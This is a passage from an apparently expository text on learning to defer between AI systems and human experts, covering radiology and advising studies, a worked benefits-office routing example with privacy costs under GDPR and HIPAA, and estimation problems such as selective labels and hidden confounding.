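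Another weakness of the application is that admission can itself affect the outcome, since a patient in hospital is more likely to have a procedure than the same patient at home. If some of these procedures were unnecessary, the doctors' admissions would look like foresight. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist usually makes the later decision about treatment, and they count readmissions to catch wrongful discharges. Both reduce the problem, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome.

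### When the human's decision changes the outcome

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to decisions meant to change the outcome. The subjects were academic advisers at Georgia State University, whose software flagged students at risk of failing. The advisers then met students and chose how to help. For example, one student had a medical condition and couldn't walk far, so the adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together.

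The data came from a randomised trial of an intensive advising programme, which raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%. In the first four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the 520 students in the programme and logged which of 20 listed interventions they used.

Schechtman and colleagues call an intervention "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

- It improves the student's outcome.
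- The adviser chose it because of something the algorithm couldn't see.
- It helps this student more because of that private fact.

They prove that records of student data, interventions and outcomes cannot establish all three, because different mechanisms can produce identical records. Expert targeting produces a link between intervention and outcome among similar students, unless effects cancel exactly, which is unlikely. But the link can also exist without expert targeting.

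A rejection of $H_0$ guarantees only that the intervention changed the outcome for some students, that something outside the data influenced the adviser who assigned it, or both. Suppose the adviser assigns tutoring at random, and the tutoring works. Among students the algorithm cannot tell apart, those with tutoring do better, so the test rejects $H_0$ although the adviser knew nothing extra. Now suppose she offers tutoring to students who tell her about a family emergency. They do worse than similar students, and the test rejects $H_0$ whether the tutoring helped them a little or not at all.

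Five interventions passed the test at the 5% level. Without a correction for the number of tests, checking 20 interventions against two outcomes, such as grades and staying enrolled, would produce about two such results by chance. Schechtman and colleagues estimate from their results that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly expertly targeted. This figure is closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The data also lacked the university's old risk scores, so the software's flags could have prompted some interventions that appear to rely on private information.

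The advisers' notes are better evidence of what they knew. They wrote 1,888 comments on their meetings, in which the researchers found many references to money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. An office that runs the swapping test could collect similar evidence by asking reviewers to write down the fact that decided each case.

The benefits office can avoid part of the problem by choosing an outcome that its decision doesn't affect. A refusal doesn't change whether the claimant was entitled to the benefit, so the original test works if the outcome is entitlement. It doesn't work if the outcome is whether the claimant later falls into debt, because the refusal may cause the debt.

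### An experiment with 227 radiologists

An experiment can measure the value of private information directly by giving it to some readers and withholding it from others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. They released the first version in 2023 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, without peer review, and last revised it in August 2026.

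Every radiologist saw chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, and with both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. It can settle questions the image leaves open. For example, a cloudy area on the film may be pus or blood, and if the patient has no cough, pneumonia becomes less likely and cancer more likely.

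The AI was trained on CheXpert, the X-ray collection that Mou and colleagues also used. Its only input was the image. Its developers had no patient histories to train it on, for the logistical and legal reasons described above, although in an ordinary hospital the radiologist has the patient's history on screen.

The researchers divided the radiologists among three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and saw no patient twice.
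- 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI's predictions and then with them.

For each condition a patient might have, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether to treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Five chest specialists from another hospital, Mount Sinai, had read every case with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's probability was from this standard, so a radiologist who gave 30% for a finding that was present had a deviation of 0.70.

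The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's probability and the AI's would have reached 0.88. Among cases with the same AI prediction, radiologists working without the AI still gave higher probabilities when the finding was present than when it was absent. They therefore had information that the AI's prediction lacked, as in the version of the swapping test that pairs cases by score.

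The table gives the average effects, with standard errors in brackets.

| | X-ray alone | Change with history | Change with AI predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the standard | 0.226 | −0.009 (0.004) | +0.003 (0.004) |
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 0.212 | −0.001 (0.002) | −0.040 (0.003) |
| Seconds per patient | 154 | +8.1 (2.5) | +5.9 (2.3) |

Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists 4% closer to the standard. Seeing the AI's predictions brought them no closer on average, although the radiologists moved towards those predictions and took slightly longer. History helped about as much with the AI's predictions as without them. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants were as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the films.

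The gain from history is small, but so is its cost. At the $3.60 a minute that Agarwal and colleagues use for a radiologist's time, 8.1 seconds cost about 49 cents. For a single finding, a gain of 0.009 covers that cost if turning a confident wrong assessment into a confident right one is worth more than about $54. An exposure cost for opening the history would raise the $54 threshold.

### Why the AI's predictions didn't help

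The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's prediction improved the radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but made them worse when the AI was unsure. A person who weighed evidence correctly would never do worse on average with more information.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. In this model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds of a finding by 10 multiplied them by about 1.8. The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, even though both had looked at the same film, so a shadow the radiologist had already noticed could count twice.

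Underweighting alone would only have made the gains smaller. Double counting can do harm, because an AI prediction lower than the radiologist's own estimate can still push her estimate up. According to the model, double counting would do no harm on about a quarter of the readings, and there the AI's predictions reduced the deviation by 0.095. On the rest they increased it by 0.03 to 0.04, which cancelled the gain. The researchers registered the experiment in advance but not this model.

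### Dividing the cases when time has a price

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read which films. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared three options: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, about what they paid, and the cost of the AI at zero. From the radiologists' own choices about treatment, they estimated that a false alarm costs half as much as a missed diagnosis. They didn't know the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, $m$, so they repeated the analysis for values from $1 to $100,000.

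This is the cost-based rule with a fixed price. A film should go to the radiologist if her reading reduces the expected loss by more than $10/m$ missed diagnoses, where $m$ is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars. That threshold is a tenth of a missed diagnosis per film if a missed diagnosis costs \$100, and a thousandth if it costs \$10,000.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case when a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. When it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing cases this way leads to fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every film alone, at 2.8 minutes each. The results were similar for the other finding, and when the researchers charged for actual reading time instead of a flat $10.

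If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the best policy would be different. The share of cases given to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction would rise steeply once a missed diagnosis cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a perfect reader would make the same decisions on them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should for now work separately from the AI rather than use its predictions, unless training can correct their mistakes.

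That conclusion supports the design of learning to defer, in which one party decides each case alone. The conclusion applies to an image classifier that gives probabilities, and the researchers leave open whether it holds for generative AI. The analysis assumes that another radiologist is always available for $10, but a hospital with a fixed staff would have to use the shadow price of its radiologists' time. It considers one finding at a time and ignores the possibility that radiologists read differently when they know they get only difficult films. The division of cases depends only on the AI's prediction, so it can't send radiologists the films on which the patient's history would help most.

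### Expert opinion as the standard

The experiment measured agreement with five specialists, who could all be wrong about a patient. Agarwal and colleagues defend this choice on practical grounds. Most of these conditions have no definitive test. For example, an enlarged heart shows up only on an image, during surgery or at autopsy. Where tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition, which creates the problem of selective labels. The FDA often uses similar panels to assess medical AI, and an average of several experts is usually more reliable than any one of them.

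The objection is most serious for the finding about history, because the specialists had read the same notes as the radiologists in the history condition. The notes could have pushed both groups towards the same conclusion, right or wrong, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy. The researchers repeated their analysis with other standards, and the results allow a partial check.

| Standard | Effect of history on deviation | Share of radiologists less accurate than the AI |
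|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, with history | −0.009 (0.004) | 78% |
| Other participants, with history | −0.014 (0.004) | 43% |
| Other participants, X-ray alone | +0.003 (0.004) | 48% |
| Five specialists, clear cases only | −0.004 (0.003) | 61% |

The benefit of history disappears when the standard comes from readers who saw only the X-ray. History may still be useful, because that standard is biased in the other direction, against history. If a note about a cough correctly points to pneumonia, a radiologist who uses it will disagree with readers who never saw it, and her correct diagnosis will count as an error. We would expect this pattern whether history improves diagnosis or only makes readers agree.

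Two other checks weaken the finding somewhat. The effect of history is too small to distinguish from zero on clear cases, and also after correcting for radiologists whose stated probabilities are systematically too high or too low, where it is −0.002. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as qualitatively robust. That is fair for the effect of the AI's predictions, which did not reduce the deviation by more than 0.006 under any of these standards and in one case increased it by 0.019. The value of history is less certain, and so is the claim that the AI beats 78% of radiologists, since it beats fewer than half when other participants set the standard.

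To settle this, a hospital would need the true diagnosis for a random sample of patients, including those nobody suspected of being ill. The benefits office is in a better position because it can fully investigate a random sample of claims, whatever the caseworker or the AI decided, and then measure how often the medical file led to the correct decision.

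## Routing cases whose key information only a human may see

Suppose the benefits office investigates a sample of type C claims and finds that in 40 of every 100, the medical file contradicts what the claimant wrote on the form. The AI, which sees only the form, gets 66% of these wrong. In the other 60, the file agrees with the form, and the AI gets 6% wrong. Overall, it gets 30% wrong, as in the original example. A caseworker who has read the file gets 5% wrong in both groups.

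Caseworkers should spend their time on the 40 claims with a contradiction. But all 100 forms look alike to the AI, so the rejector can't pick out those 40.

### Acting on an average

Write $u$ for the private information in a case and $s(x,u)$ for the saving from sending the case to a human, after subtracting exposure, waiting and time. A policy that knew $u$ would defer whenever $s(x,u)>0$. The rejector knows only $x$, so the best it can do is to defer when the average saving among cases that look the same is positive:

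$$\mathbb{E}[\,s(x,U)\mid X=x\,]>0.$$

The loss from not knowing $u$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{s(x,U),0\}\mid X=x\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[s(x,U)\mid X=x],\,0\big\}.$$

At the office's shadow price of 1.75 a minute, a 12-minute review counts as a loss of 21. Deferring a claim with a contradiction avoids errors worth 61 but adds losses of 4 in exposure and 21 in time, for a net saving of 36. Deferring any other claim avoids errors worth only 1, for a net loss of 24. The average over type C claims is $0.4\times 36-0.6\times 24=0$, so the shadow price alone didn't settle whether to defer them. Deferring only the claims with contradictions would save an average of 14.4 per type C claim, so the losses in time and extra exposure from identifying those claims should average no more than that.

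*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) describes a model in which experts may have information the AI lacks. The component that chooses between experts can learn which kinds of case an expert tends to get right, but it usually can't imitate her, because nobody knows how much weight she gives to the additional information. The system can also send a case to several experts and combine their answers. On a set of posts labelled by crowdworkers, it was more accurate than a classifier alone and than existing methods for allocating tasks to crowdworkers.

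Handing over the whole case is only one way to use what a human knows.

| Arrangement | What the human supplies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the case | A decision | The human |
| Ask for the missing fact | One fact | The AI, or a human if the fact calls for review |
| Correct the human's answer | An answer that serves as evidence | The AI |
| Give the human extra material | A decision made with that material | The human |

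### A one-minute question

The office could have a caseworker open each type C file for one minute and check only whether it contradicts the form. She would then fully review the 40 claims with a contradiction and leave the other 60 to the AI.

| | Review all 100 | Ask, then review 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1,200 | 580 |
| Errors prevented | 25 | 24.4 |
| Exposure cost | 400 | 400 |
| Saving | 2,100 | 2,040 |
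| Saving per minute | 1.75 | 3.52 |

Asking gives up a saving of 60 and frees 620 minutes, enough to review 124 type B claims. The day's total saving is then 3,280, compared with 2,336 under the earlier greedy plan. Type B claims now get the last available minutes, so the shadow price rises to 2.00.

The quick look doesn't have to be very reliable, because asking would save more per minute than type B reviews as long as the caseworker missed fewer than about 59% of the contradictions. The main drawback is greater exposure, since this plan opens 100 files and the greedy plan opened only 16. If the exposure cost were above 12.8 a file instead of 4, the office should review all the type B claims first and use the remaining time for questions.

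The AI itself could also use the answer. If a claim can only be granted or refused, reversing the AI's decisions on the contradicted claims would cut its error rate on them from 66% to 34%. Asking and reversing would save 880 in 100 minutes. A full review after that would lower the error rate to 5%, which is worth 2.42 a minute, so on an ordinary day the caseworker should still do it. With only 300 minutes, the office should ask about all 100 claims, review 16 of the contradicted ones and let the AI reverse its decision on the other 24. Those 24 claimants could fairly object that nobody had looked into why their file and form disagreed.

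### Letting the model decide with the human's fact

The AI can do much better than reverse its decision if it has learned from past cases how to combine the human's fact with its own information. In the example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* in which every deferral policy fails, each case belongs to one of four classes, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The AI sees one fact, such as a summary of the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns the other from the patient's spoken history. The AI and the doctor can each rule out two classes but have to guess between the other two. A deferral policy only chooses whose guess to use, while a model that has both facts is always right.

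The example depends on the doctor not seeing the vital signs. If she had both facts, she would always be right too, and deferring would work as well as asking. Caseworkers in the benefits office can read both the form and the file, so asking questions there saves time but doesn't improve accuracy.

The method trains two predictors: $f$, which uses only the features, and $g$, which also uses the human's feedback $h$. A selection rule decides when to ask. With $\ell$ as the loss from a prediction and $\beta$ as the largest share of cases on which the system may ask, the optimal rule is to ask when

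$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(x,H),Y)\mid x]>\tau_\beta .$$

The threshold $\tau_\beta$ is the lowest non-negative value that keeps questions within the budget. If the system may ask on a tenth of cases, it asks on those where the expected improvement is in the top tenth, as long as it is positive. When all questions take the same time, the threshold works like a Lagrange multiplier on the budget. The rule averages over $H$ because the system must decide whether to ask before it hears the answer.

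The researchers tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, where the task was to judge whether the patient was healthy. At least three doctors had recorded whether they saw each of four conditions on each X-ray. When the simulated doctor gave only a verdict of healthy or not, asking did no better than deferring. When the model instead received the share of doctors who had reported each condition, asking was up to about 5% more accurate than deferring. Asking beat both the doctor alone and the model alone only when the model decided no more than 5% of cases without help.

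A detailed answer was therefore more useful than a verdict, but the comparison gave asking an advantage because the shares came from several doctors, while the deferral system received one simulated doctor's verdict. A single radiologist can't provide such shares, although she could state her confidence in each finding.

When the researchers trained $g$ first and then trained $f$ and the selection rule around it, the system relied too much on $g$ and $f$ learned poorly. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per question during training improved accuracy by up to about 16% when the AI decided 90% of cases alone. Narasimhan and colleagues had found that such a penalty made underfitting worse with the older joint losses, so its effect depends on the loss.

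### Correcting the human's answer

An expert's prediction can be wrong and still contain information the AI lacks. In the earlier example from Alur and colleagues, the expert used only the signs of $X$ and $U$ to predict their sum. She was less accurate than the AI, so a deferral policy based on average error would never consult her. But the AI has access to $X$, which can be used to correct her predictions. When $X=6$, adding 5 to her prediction turns 2 into 7 and 0 into 5, which are the correct outcomes.

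Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, developed a method that learns such corrections during use. Their illustration is a weather model that follows daily temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. Let $h$ be the system's own prediction and $m$ the expert's answer. If the system consults the expert, its final prediction is

$$\hat y=m+\Delta(m-h).$$

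The function $\Delta$ turns the disagreement between expert and system into a correction. In the experiments it is a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant bias or move answers closer to the system's own when they differ too much. The system chooses both the expert and $\Delta$ before requesting the answer, so it must estimate how useful the corrected answer will be.

It is difficult to judge an expert's usefulness early on, because even a useful expert looks inaccurate before the system has learned to correct her answers. If the system then stops consulting her, it never gets the answers it needs to learn the correction. The method therefore favours experts whose corrected answers might be better than its current estimate, and it limits the influence of the most uncertain observations.

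Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on one synthetic data stream and three streams of weather data. Its average cost, including fees, was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than the best rival's. All seven rivals used the experts' answers without correcting them. When another routing method used the same corrections, it matched Montreuil and colleagues' method on three of the four streams, so the gain probably comes mostly from the corrections. As fees on one stream rose fiftyfold, the share of rounds with a consultation fell from 96% to 0.1%.

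The experts were prediction models and simulated sensors, which don't react to correction, but a caseworker who notices that the system always reduces her estimates may start to raise them. The method also needs the true outcome after every round, even when it consulted no one. Because it predicts quantities, it would suit yes-or-no decisions less well than estimates, such as the hours of care a claimant needs. If the law gives the final decision to a person, the office can't treat that person's answer as evidence for the AI to adjust.

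### Choosing the reader and the file together

Information that helps one expert may be useless to another. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* illustrates this with a bank that checks a card payment. One model specialises in transactions and another in account security. The bank can buy the account's recent history, a report on the device that made the payment, or neither. The history may help the transaction model recognise a normal purchase, while the device report may help the security model detect a stolen account. The policy compares all six ways to pair a model with one of these three options, and picks one before seeing the history or the report.

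A policy trained by multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of source can pick the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert's total penalty is 0.10 without a source and 0.90 with a heavily penalised one, while the second expert's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the source. But one version of the product loss scores each expert by $2\sqrt{ab}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the expert's two penalties. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so training favours the second. In a benefits office, a high penalty for exposing a file nobody needs to open could therefore steer claims away from the best caseworker.

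The paper's own method avoids this by estimating errors first and adding fees only when it makes a decision, so an office could change an exposure cost without retraining. The method picks one expert without extra sources as a reference and estimates how often each combination fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference is wrong on a fifth of similar cases, the combination's error rate is $0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.6=20\%$. In the paper, a source has the same fee whoever reads it, but an office could easily set a different fee for each pair of reader and file.

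On a fact-checking task and a fraud task, the method had the lowest average cost at every fee for the sources. Its margins over the most similar method were small, for example 0.576 against 0.584 and 0.253 against 0.258. All the experts were again models.

Training also exposes people's data, because someone has to open files to learn how useful they are. The method can learn from records with only some of the sources open by giving those sources more weight. If it opens one of four at random, it counts each observation four times. With a limit of 8,000 source readings on the fraud task, spreading them over more records gave a cost of 0.256, while opening all four sources on fewer records gave 0.263. In an office, spreading the readings would expose less of each person's data but affect more people.

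### Giving the decider more to look at

Extra material can also make a human's decisions worse. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, study systems in which a human makes every decision and a policy controls what she sees. They call this "selective disclosure", though it has nothing to do with privacy. In their experiments, the extra material was an AI's prediction or a short list of likely answers.

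The policy estimates the human's error rate with and without the material, and shows the material where the difference is largest. The estimates require decisions on the same cases from one group that saw the material and another that didn't. When spotting fraudulent emails, people were right 79% of the time without the AI's prediction and 76% with it. When the policy could show the prediction on up to 30% of emails, accuracy was 81%. Showing it on the emails where a classifier was least certain never did better than showing nothing, because uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the material will help.

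In two studies with 545 participants in total, Giacchetta and colleagues then compared the policy with letting people request help themselves. On blurry photographs, accuracy was 80% with the policy and 77% with requests. On emails, it was 82% and 83%, too close to distinguish. Participants followed the advice on 96% of emails when they asked for it, but on only 85% when the policy showed it unasked. If they had always followed the advice they were shown, accuracy on emails would have been 85%.

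The same calculation would work for medical files. The office could have some caseworkers decide a sample of type C claims with the file and others decide the same claims without it. It could then open files only for the kinds of claim where reading them reduces errors enough. The email results also suggest that caseworkers may make less use of a file when the system tells them to open it than when they choose to.

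### Who may open the file

The office should count the exposure cost once for each person who opens a file. If a clerk answers the one-minute question and a caseworker does the full review, 40 files have two readers. This adds 160 in exposure cost and reduces the saving from 2,040 to 1,880, so the same person should do both. Committees like those of Keswani and colleagues would increase the exposure cost further. A second reader of a type C claim would add 4 in exposure and 24 in time, but could at best remove the remaining 5% chance of error, which is worth 5.

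Opening less of a file may reduce the exposure cost. Suppose a one-page summary is enough to answer the question, and reading it has an exposure cost of 1. The exposure cost is then 100 for the summaries and 160 for the 40 full files. The office saves 2,180, which is more than it would save by reviewing every claim in full, even if time were free.

Some readers may have no right to open certain files. The office should treat this as a constraint and remove those pairs of reader and file from the options.

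The law also limits access. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The American HIPAA rules require hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to use and share only the minimum necessary health information. They must also identify which staff need access to which kinds of information. The minimum necessary standard doesn't apply when a hospital shares a record with a doctor for treatment, so it restricts an insurer's claims department more than a hospital ward.

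Both rules require the office to justify each kind of access, but neither sets an exposure cost. A positive average saving is only part of a justification. If the summary answers the question, the office will struggle to argue that opening 100 full files is necessary. The office should also keep the estimates of how often the files change decisions.

### What the route and the answer reveal

The rejector uses only the form to decide whether a claim goes to a human, so someone who already has the form learns nothing about the medical file from the routing. A colleague without the form may still learn something, because a claim in the queue for medical review must be of type C.

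Routing after a question reveals much more. Under the office's plan, a claim gets a full review exactly when the file contradicts the form, so anyone who can read the assignment log knows the answer for every claimant. The office could also send 10 of the other 60 claims, chosen at random, to full review. This would take 120 more minutes and lower the chance that a reviewed claim has a contradiction from 100% to 80%. Anyone reading the log could still tell that the files of the remaining 50 claimants agree with their forms. Restricting access to the log protects claimants better and takes no review time.

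The human's decision can also reveal what was in the file. Suppose caseworkers review all 100 claims and a colleague can see both the AI's draft decision and the final one. If the AI and the caseworker make errors independently within each group, a disagreement between them raises the chance that the file contradicts the form from 40% to about 80%. If the office trains its next AI on these decisions, the new AI learns which forms tend to go with contradictory files, and it may be able to guess a claimant's health from her form.

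### When the AI may not have the answer

A rule that forbids the AI to use anything from the medical file also forbids it to use a caseworker's answer about that file, because even a "yes" to the question about contradictions is information about the claimant's health. Article 22 of the GDPR is one such rule. It bars fully automated significant decisions from relying on health data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. It requires safeguards in both cases.

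The office may still be able to keep most of the saving if it fixes the AI's decision before anyone opens the file:

1. The AI decides each type C claim from the form, and the system stores the decision.
2. A caseworker opens the file and marks the claim "keep" or "review".
3. If she marks it "keep", the stored decision stands. If she marks it "review", she decides the claim herself.
4. The office keeps her marks out of the AI's inputs and training data.

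The AI never receives the answer, but the saving is the same 2,040 in 580 minutes. The office loses only the option of having the AI reverse its decisions on busy days. The office would need legal advice on the 60 claims marked "keep", because a person read part of the file without deciding the claim. Her mark, which is based on health data, let an automated decision stand.

A stricter rule might forbid any record, including the mark, of the file's contents outside the medical system. A caseworker who opens a file would then have to decide the claim herself, and the rejector could again use only the average. Under the greedy plan, the office would make about 13 more wrong decisions a day than with the one-minute question and would open 84 fewer files.

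## Estimating errors and costs from past records

The calculations for the benefits office took its error rates and review times as known. A real office has to estimate them from records of past cases, which include the decision, who made it and, where known, the outcome. These records usually cover only part of what a deferral policy needs.

| The policy needs | The records usually hold | What they lack |
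|---|---|---|
| The AI's error rate for each type of case | The AI's score and decision | The correct decision on cases nobody checked |
| The human's error rate for each type | Decisions on the cases that went to a human | What the human would have decided on the rest |
| Minutes per review | The times at which someone opened and closed the case | The minutes of actual attention |
| The harm of waiting | Dates of arrival and decision | What the delay did to the person |
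| The value of private information | At best, a log of who opened which file | What the same reviewer would have decided without it |

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) argue that learning to defer often requires data that no working office has. Their running example is fraud detection in online shopping, where a model screens thousands of purchases a day and analysts check perhaps 5% of them.

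### When humans got the harder cases

Suppose half of the type B claims are hard and half are easy. Caseworkers get 15% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones wrong, and the AI gets 30% and 10% wrong. The averages are 10% and 20%, as in the original example. Suppose also that last year 90% of the hard claims went to caseworkers and 90% of the easy ones stayed with the AI. The recorded error rates are then $0.9\times 15+0.1\times 5=14\%$ for caseworkers and $0.1\times 30+0.9\times 10=12\%$ for the AI. An office that compared these two figures would stop deferring type B claims, although caseworkers have half the AI's error rate on both hard and easy claims.

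The warning sign is that the two groups of claims differed before anyone decided them, for example in the AI's confidence or the number of documents attached. Offices should expect such differences. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts review the purchases on which the model is least confident rather than a random sample.

If the records show which claims were hard, the office can compare error rates separately for hard and easy claims. If the records contain many such features, it can instead weight each claim by one over the probability that a claim like it went to the same decider. For example, suppose that out of 100 hard and 100 easy claims, the caseworkers made 13.5 errors on 90 hard claims and 0.5 on 10 easy ones. The weighted count is $13.5/0.9+0.5/0.1=20$ errors in 200 claims, which is the correct 10%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the 10 easy claims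 count as much as the 90 hard ones. The estimate is only about as reliable as one from 58 claims picked at random.

The office can also run the AI on the claims that caseworkers decided, leaving out any it was trained on. The AI would have been wrong on 28% of those claims, compared with 14% for the caseworkers. The office can't rerun the caseworkers on the claims the AI kept.

Separating hard from easy claims also improves the policy. Type B reviews take five minutes each and save 3.00 a minute on hard claims but only 1.00 on easy ones, while type C reviews save 1.75 a minute. Reviewing the 100 hard type B claims first and then 58 of type C saves 2,718 a day, compared with 2,336 under the greedy plan.

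### When only some decisions reveal the outcome

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant commits another offence while on bail only if it grants bail. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem selective labels in 2017. In the data, the outcome column is blank wherever the loan or bail was refused.

Suppose a loan officer refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of the 700 borrowers default. According to her records, she is right 95% of the time. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants would have defaulted, she refused 65 of them along with 235 people who would have repaid, so her real accuracy is 73%.

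The bank can still compare her with an AI, because a deferral policy needs only the difference between their errors. Let $D$ be the number of applicants who would default, $R$ the number refused and $F$ the number of borrowers who default. The decider refused $D-F$ people correctly, so the number of wrong refusals is

$$R-(D-F)=R-D+F.$$

Nobody knows $D$, but if the bank assigns applicants at random, $D$ is about the same for the officer and the AI and cancels when we compare them. Suppose the AI refuses 250 of another 1,000 applicants, and 45 of its borrowers default. It then makes 10 more wrong loans than the officer and about $50-10=40$ fewer wrong refusals. The officer is better only if a default costs more than four times as much as a wrong refusal. With groups this small, chance could easily shift the 40 by a dozen, so the bank would want to compare many more applicants. Leitão and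 colleagues recommend such a comparison, which weighs the share refused against the share of missed defaults.

Another remedy they mention is to fill in the missing outcomes where experts agree. If every loan officer would refuse an applicant, the bank counts the refusal as correct. This fails when the officers share a prejudice or follow the same mistaken rule.

The benefits office has a similar problem with both refusals and payments. It usually learns of a wrongful refusal from an appeal and of a wrongful payment from an audit, and neither the people who appeal nor those who are audited are typical claimants. The random checks suggested earlier solve this problem. The bank can't use them, because it would have to lend to people it expects to default.

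### Learning from rewards instead of correct answers

A system can also learn from what each decision earned, without knowing which decision was correct. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, start from records in which humans chose an action $a_i$ in every past case and received a reward $r_i$, such as the profit on a loan at the interest rate they offered. The method looks for an AI policy $\pi$ and a rejector $d$ that together maximise

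$$\sum_i\left[d(x_i)\,\big(r_i-C(x_i)\big)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i\right].$$

Here $d(x_i)$ is the probability of sending the case to a human and $C(x_i)$ is the cost of deferral. The value of deferring is what the human earned minus that cost. The value of the AI has to be estimated from past cases in which the human happened to take the action the AI would take. The term $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated probability that the human would take that action, and dividing by it gives rare actions more weight. If a loan officer offered the higher rate to one in five similar applicants, each of those loans counts five times when estimating the value of a policy that always offers the higher rate.

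When there are several reviewers, the method also divides by the probability that the case would be assigned to the reviewer who decided it. This corrects for unequal assignment among reviewers, provided the records contain everything that influenced the assignment.

The researchers tested the method on sentences from biomedical papers that five crowdworkers had labelled. A correct label earned a reward of 1, and the training records included the reward only for the label the worker had chosen. The table gives total rewards on a test set of about 300 sentences.

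| Cost per human answer | Random worker | AI alone | Joint policy | Joint policy that also picks the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 | 257.3 |
| 0.10 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| 0.30 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

When human answers cost little, most of the gain comes from choosing which worker to ask. The learned policy never used the weakest worker, who was right 64% of the time. But giving every sentence to the best worker, who was right 93% of the time, would have earned more than the policy at each of three costs. It would have earned about 279 at no cost, 264 at a cost of 0.05 and 249 at 0.10. An office could rarely send everything to one person, but it should include that rule in its comparison.

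The method needs past reviewers to have tried each action at least occasionally in every kind of case. If caseworkers always refuse claims that lack a signature, the records can't show what happens when someone grants one. Gao and colleagues propose treating an action that experts never take as a bad one. This was reasonable in their data on offensive tweets, where annotators earned an average of 0.478 out of a possible 0.5 when they almost always chose the same label, compared with 0.038 when they were nearly evenly split. In one test, the assumption raised the AI's total reward from 85 to 108. But it would also teach an AI to copy any mistake that every caseworker makes, and the researchers advise checking it carefully.

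Their main assumption is that past decisions depended only on recorded facts and chance. They consider this defensible when the decision-maker worked from information the system stored. It is false when she used private information, and such information is often the reason for deferring to her.

### When the private fact distorts the records

Hidden confounding arises when a factor missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, 100 patients may look identical to an AI even though half of them are frail, which the doctor can see but the records don't show. These invented figures give the chance of recovery.

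| | Share the doctor treats | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy patients | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Frail patients | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Treating every patient would lower recovery from the doctor's 72% to 65%, because treatment harms the frail. Treatment looks better than this in the records because the doctor is skilled at choosing whom to treat. Treated patients are mostly sturdy, so 80% of them recover, compared with 64% of the untreated. Treatment therefore appears to raise the chance of recovery by 16 points, and an AI that treats everyone appears likely to reach 80%. Since that estimate is higher than the doctor's 72%, the method of Gao and colleagues would keep these patients for the AI.

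More records of the same kind wouldn't help, and such records can't prove that the problem exists. The swapping test from Alur and colleagues can give a warning, as can reviewers' notes that mention facts the database has no field for. The surest remedies are to start recording the missing fact or to assign some treatments at random. The benefits office can avoid the problem by checking claims at random, but not by relying on claims that staff checked because something seemed odd.

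### Putting bounds on the distortion

If the office can do neither, it can assume a limit on how strong the hidden factor is and work out the best and worst outcomes consistent with the records. The usual limit is the marginal sensitivity model. Let $e(x)$ be the share of similar-looking patients who received treatment, and $e(x,u)$ the share among those who also have the hidden trait $u$. The model assumes that

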